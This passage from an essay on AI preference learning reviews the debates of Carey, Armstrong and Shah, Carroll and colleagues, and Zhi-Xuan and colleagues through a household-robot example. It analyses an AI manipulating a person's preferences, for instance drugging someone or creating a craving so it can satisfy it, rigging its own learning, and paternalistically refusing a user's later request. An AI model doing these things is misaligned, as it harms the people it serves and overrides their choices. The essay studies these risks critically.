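Carey's own proposal is a small shutdown module, separate from the rest of the system and simple enough for programmers to verify. It should work even if the reward function, the prior and the list of actions are all wrong, and the rest of the system should have no reason to remove it and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible, but the paper doesn't supply one. In the household robot, "stop" would work regardless of what the robot believes. This would limit the harm a mistaken robot can do, but it wouldn't get the resident any fruit.

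### Creating a craving and reading it as a preference

So far, the resident's preferences have stayed fixed while the robot learned about them. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong considers an AI that can change what a person asks for. The AI makes an assumption he criticises, that people know their own reward function and are noisily rational. If it gives someone heroin, the person will ask for more, and the AI will conclude that they value it. Armstrong argues that the AI's best policy is then to drug the person, because this creates a preference it can easily satisfy.

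The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 study on learning people's biases from data, replied that this depends on how the AI is built. He agreed that it would happen in a system with two parts: an *estimator* that infers rewards from behaviour by a fixed rule, and an *actor* that chooses actions to get the highest score from the estimator. The actor's predictions include the drug's effect on requests, but the estimator's rule ignores it, so the actor can exploit the estimator's mistake, which Shah calls rigging the learning process.

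He argues that the best policy in an assistance game can't do this. A single system chooses actions and learns from them, and its actions don't affect the one true reward function. Its beliefs must therefore obey *conservation of expected evidence*, meaning that its prior equals the probability-weighted average of its possible posteriors.

Suppose a robot is 40% sure that the resident likes a new brand of crisps, and offers a taste. Someone who likes them asks for more 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't asks 20% of the time. A request raises the robot's estimate to 75%, and no request lowers it to about 8%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 40%. Now suppose the crisps contain something so addictive that everyone asks for more. A robot that knows this learns nothing from a request and stays at 40%. In the two-part system, the estimator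 would still raise its estimate to 75%, and the actor could predict this before offering the taste.

Shah accepts that a single system can still do harm if its choice model is wrong. It might give someone heroin as an experiment, wrongly conclude from their requests that they love it, and give them more. But it would not give them the drug in order to change its own estimate.

Armstrong replies that the problem can arise without two parts, and that the AI would not classify any of this as rigging. Suppose the AI can already predict that the person will refuse heroin before having had it and ask for it afterwards. If it has to assume that the person is noisily rational and knows what they want, it can infer that heroin is worth little to someone who has never had it and a great deal to someone who has. Giving the person heroin then best serves the inferred preference, even though no part of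 the system has misled another.

Shah and Armstrong agree that an assistance game with a bad choice model can end with the robot supplying the drug. Shah claims only that a single system has no incentive, under the game's own prior, to manipulate its own learning. Armstrong replies that this offers little protection if the assumed link between behaviour and reward is wrong. Shah's argument is a good reason for a household robot to include the effects of its own help in the model it learns from, but it doesn't settle whether a craving is a preference.

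Shah also notes that in such a game a person can't go from not wanting the drug to wanting it, because the reward stays fixed. If a real person's wants do change this way, the policy that was best in the game may not be best for them.

### Preferences that the robot can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a person's reward function is fixed. In its model, a person's state of mind θ determines how they judge each action, and the AI's actions can change θ. Two versions of the same person can therefore disagree about what the AI should have done. The researchers call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every version of the person that could arise.

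Suppose the robot is planning 30 evenings for the resident, who currently dislikes crisps and rates an evening with them at −1. After one evening of crisps, the resident acquires a taste for them and rates each further evening with crisps at 1. An evening without crisps is worth 0 and removes the taste. The robot's best plan depends on which version of the resident it tries to satisfy.

| Tastes that count | What the robot does | Main weakness |
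|---|---|---|
| The resident's at each moment | Brings crisps every evening, for a total of 28 | Rewards creating tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| The resident's at the end | Brings crisps every evening | Ignores any earlier objection |
| The resident's at the start | Never brings crisps | Can lock in a taste the resident would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the robot | Never brings crisps | Gives up on improving their tastes |
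| Every version that could arise | Never brings crisps | Often allows the robot to do nothing at all |

The last row is the researchers' own proposal. The robot may influence the resident only if every version of the resident would rate the result at least as highly as having no robot. It could still wash the fruit bowl, since both versions would presumably welcome that.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all, and find that each one either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the others forbids any influence on tastes. Another looks only one step ahead, so a system following it can still show people clickbait, because the rule doesn't count the later loss of trust. The eighth picks one set of preferences as the correct one and always serves it. Carroll and colleagues say that methods that correct for cognitive biases follow this rule, which would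 include a robot that decides the resident "really" prefers fruit.

Serving the preferences someone starts with can also change them for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one even though he hates it.

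These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in a home. They do support the more general point that we can't tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable. If we replace the crisps with physiotherapy exercises that the resident dislikes at first but is later glad to have done, the numbers stay the same, but many people would want the robot to persist. The researchers also assume that the AI already knows what each version of the person prefers and how those preferences change, so better inference would not remove the problem.

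### Choices as made or aims endorsed

The remaining disagreement is about paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Carroll and colleagues give an example that the household robot could face any evening. For health reasons, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food.

One reason to serve the later request is how little the robot knows. It can call the request a lapse only by making a normative assumption, which Alice may reject. She may also have learned something since, such as a good result from her doctor. If the robot wrongly refuses, the mistake harms her, and the robot doesn't get to observe a choice that might have corrected its model. Even if the robot is right, many people think an adult is entitled to eat badly.

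On the other hand, a person's own choice can conflict with what she is trying to do with her life. A smoker who wants to quit may ask a robot for help because she expects to ask it for cigarettes later, and a robot that keeps them stocked serves her poorly. Deferring to whatever people choose doesn't make the robot neutral either, since it may also decide where to put the cigarettes, which affects the choice. The taste itself may even come from an addictive environment, possibly one that the robot helped create.

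Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant serving someone across many situations should aim to satisfy neither the latest request nor an inferred utility function. They accept that a utility function can work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Over months, though, preferences change and depend on the situation, and many derive from deeper values.

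A common proposal is to serve *informed* preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew more or had thought longer. This works when a resident eats crisps because they wrongly believe the fruit bowl is empty. It doesn't settle which preferences to serve when their values change through drift, deliberate choice or adaptation to their surroundings, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

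Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest judging the assistant by the standards of its role instead. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, or apply preferences from one situation to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It understands the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and might refuse a request to harm them.

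This fits the household robot better than maximising an estimate of u. For example, it would count against using a preference learned from evening snacks to change the dinner menu. But the standards can conflict. Respecting Alice's autonomy favours ordering the fast food, while giving priority to her deeper values favours refusing. The paper doesn't rank the standards, and says society will have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance.

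Until it does, the robot can ask the resident to settle some conflicts in advance. When the resident asks at lunch for the crisps to go in the cupboard, the robot can ask what it should do if they want them at nine. They might agree that it will bring whatever the resident requests, but that crisps will take five minutes, the same as fruit. An impatient resident who values fruit more would then ask for fruit, as when the packet was in the cupboard. One who prefers crisps would still get them, five minutes late. If the wait is more annoying than helpful, the resident can cancel it at lunch the next day, when neither snack is in front of them.
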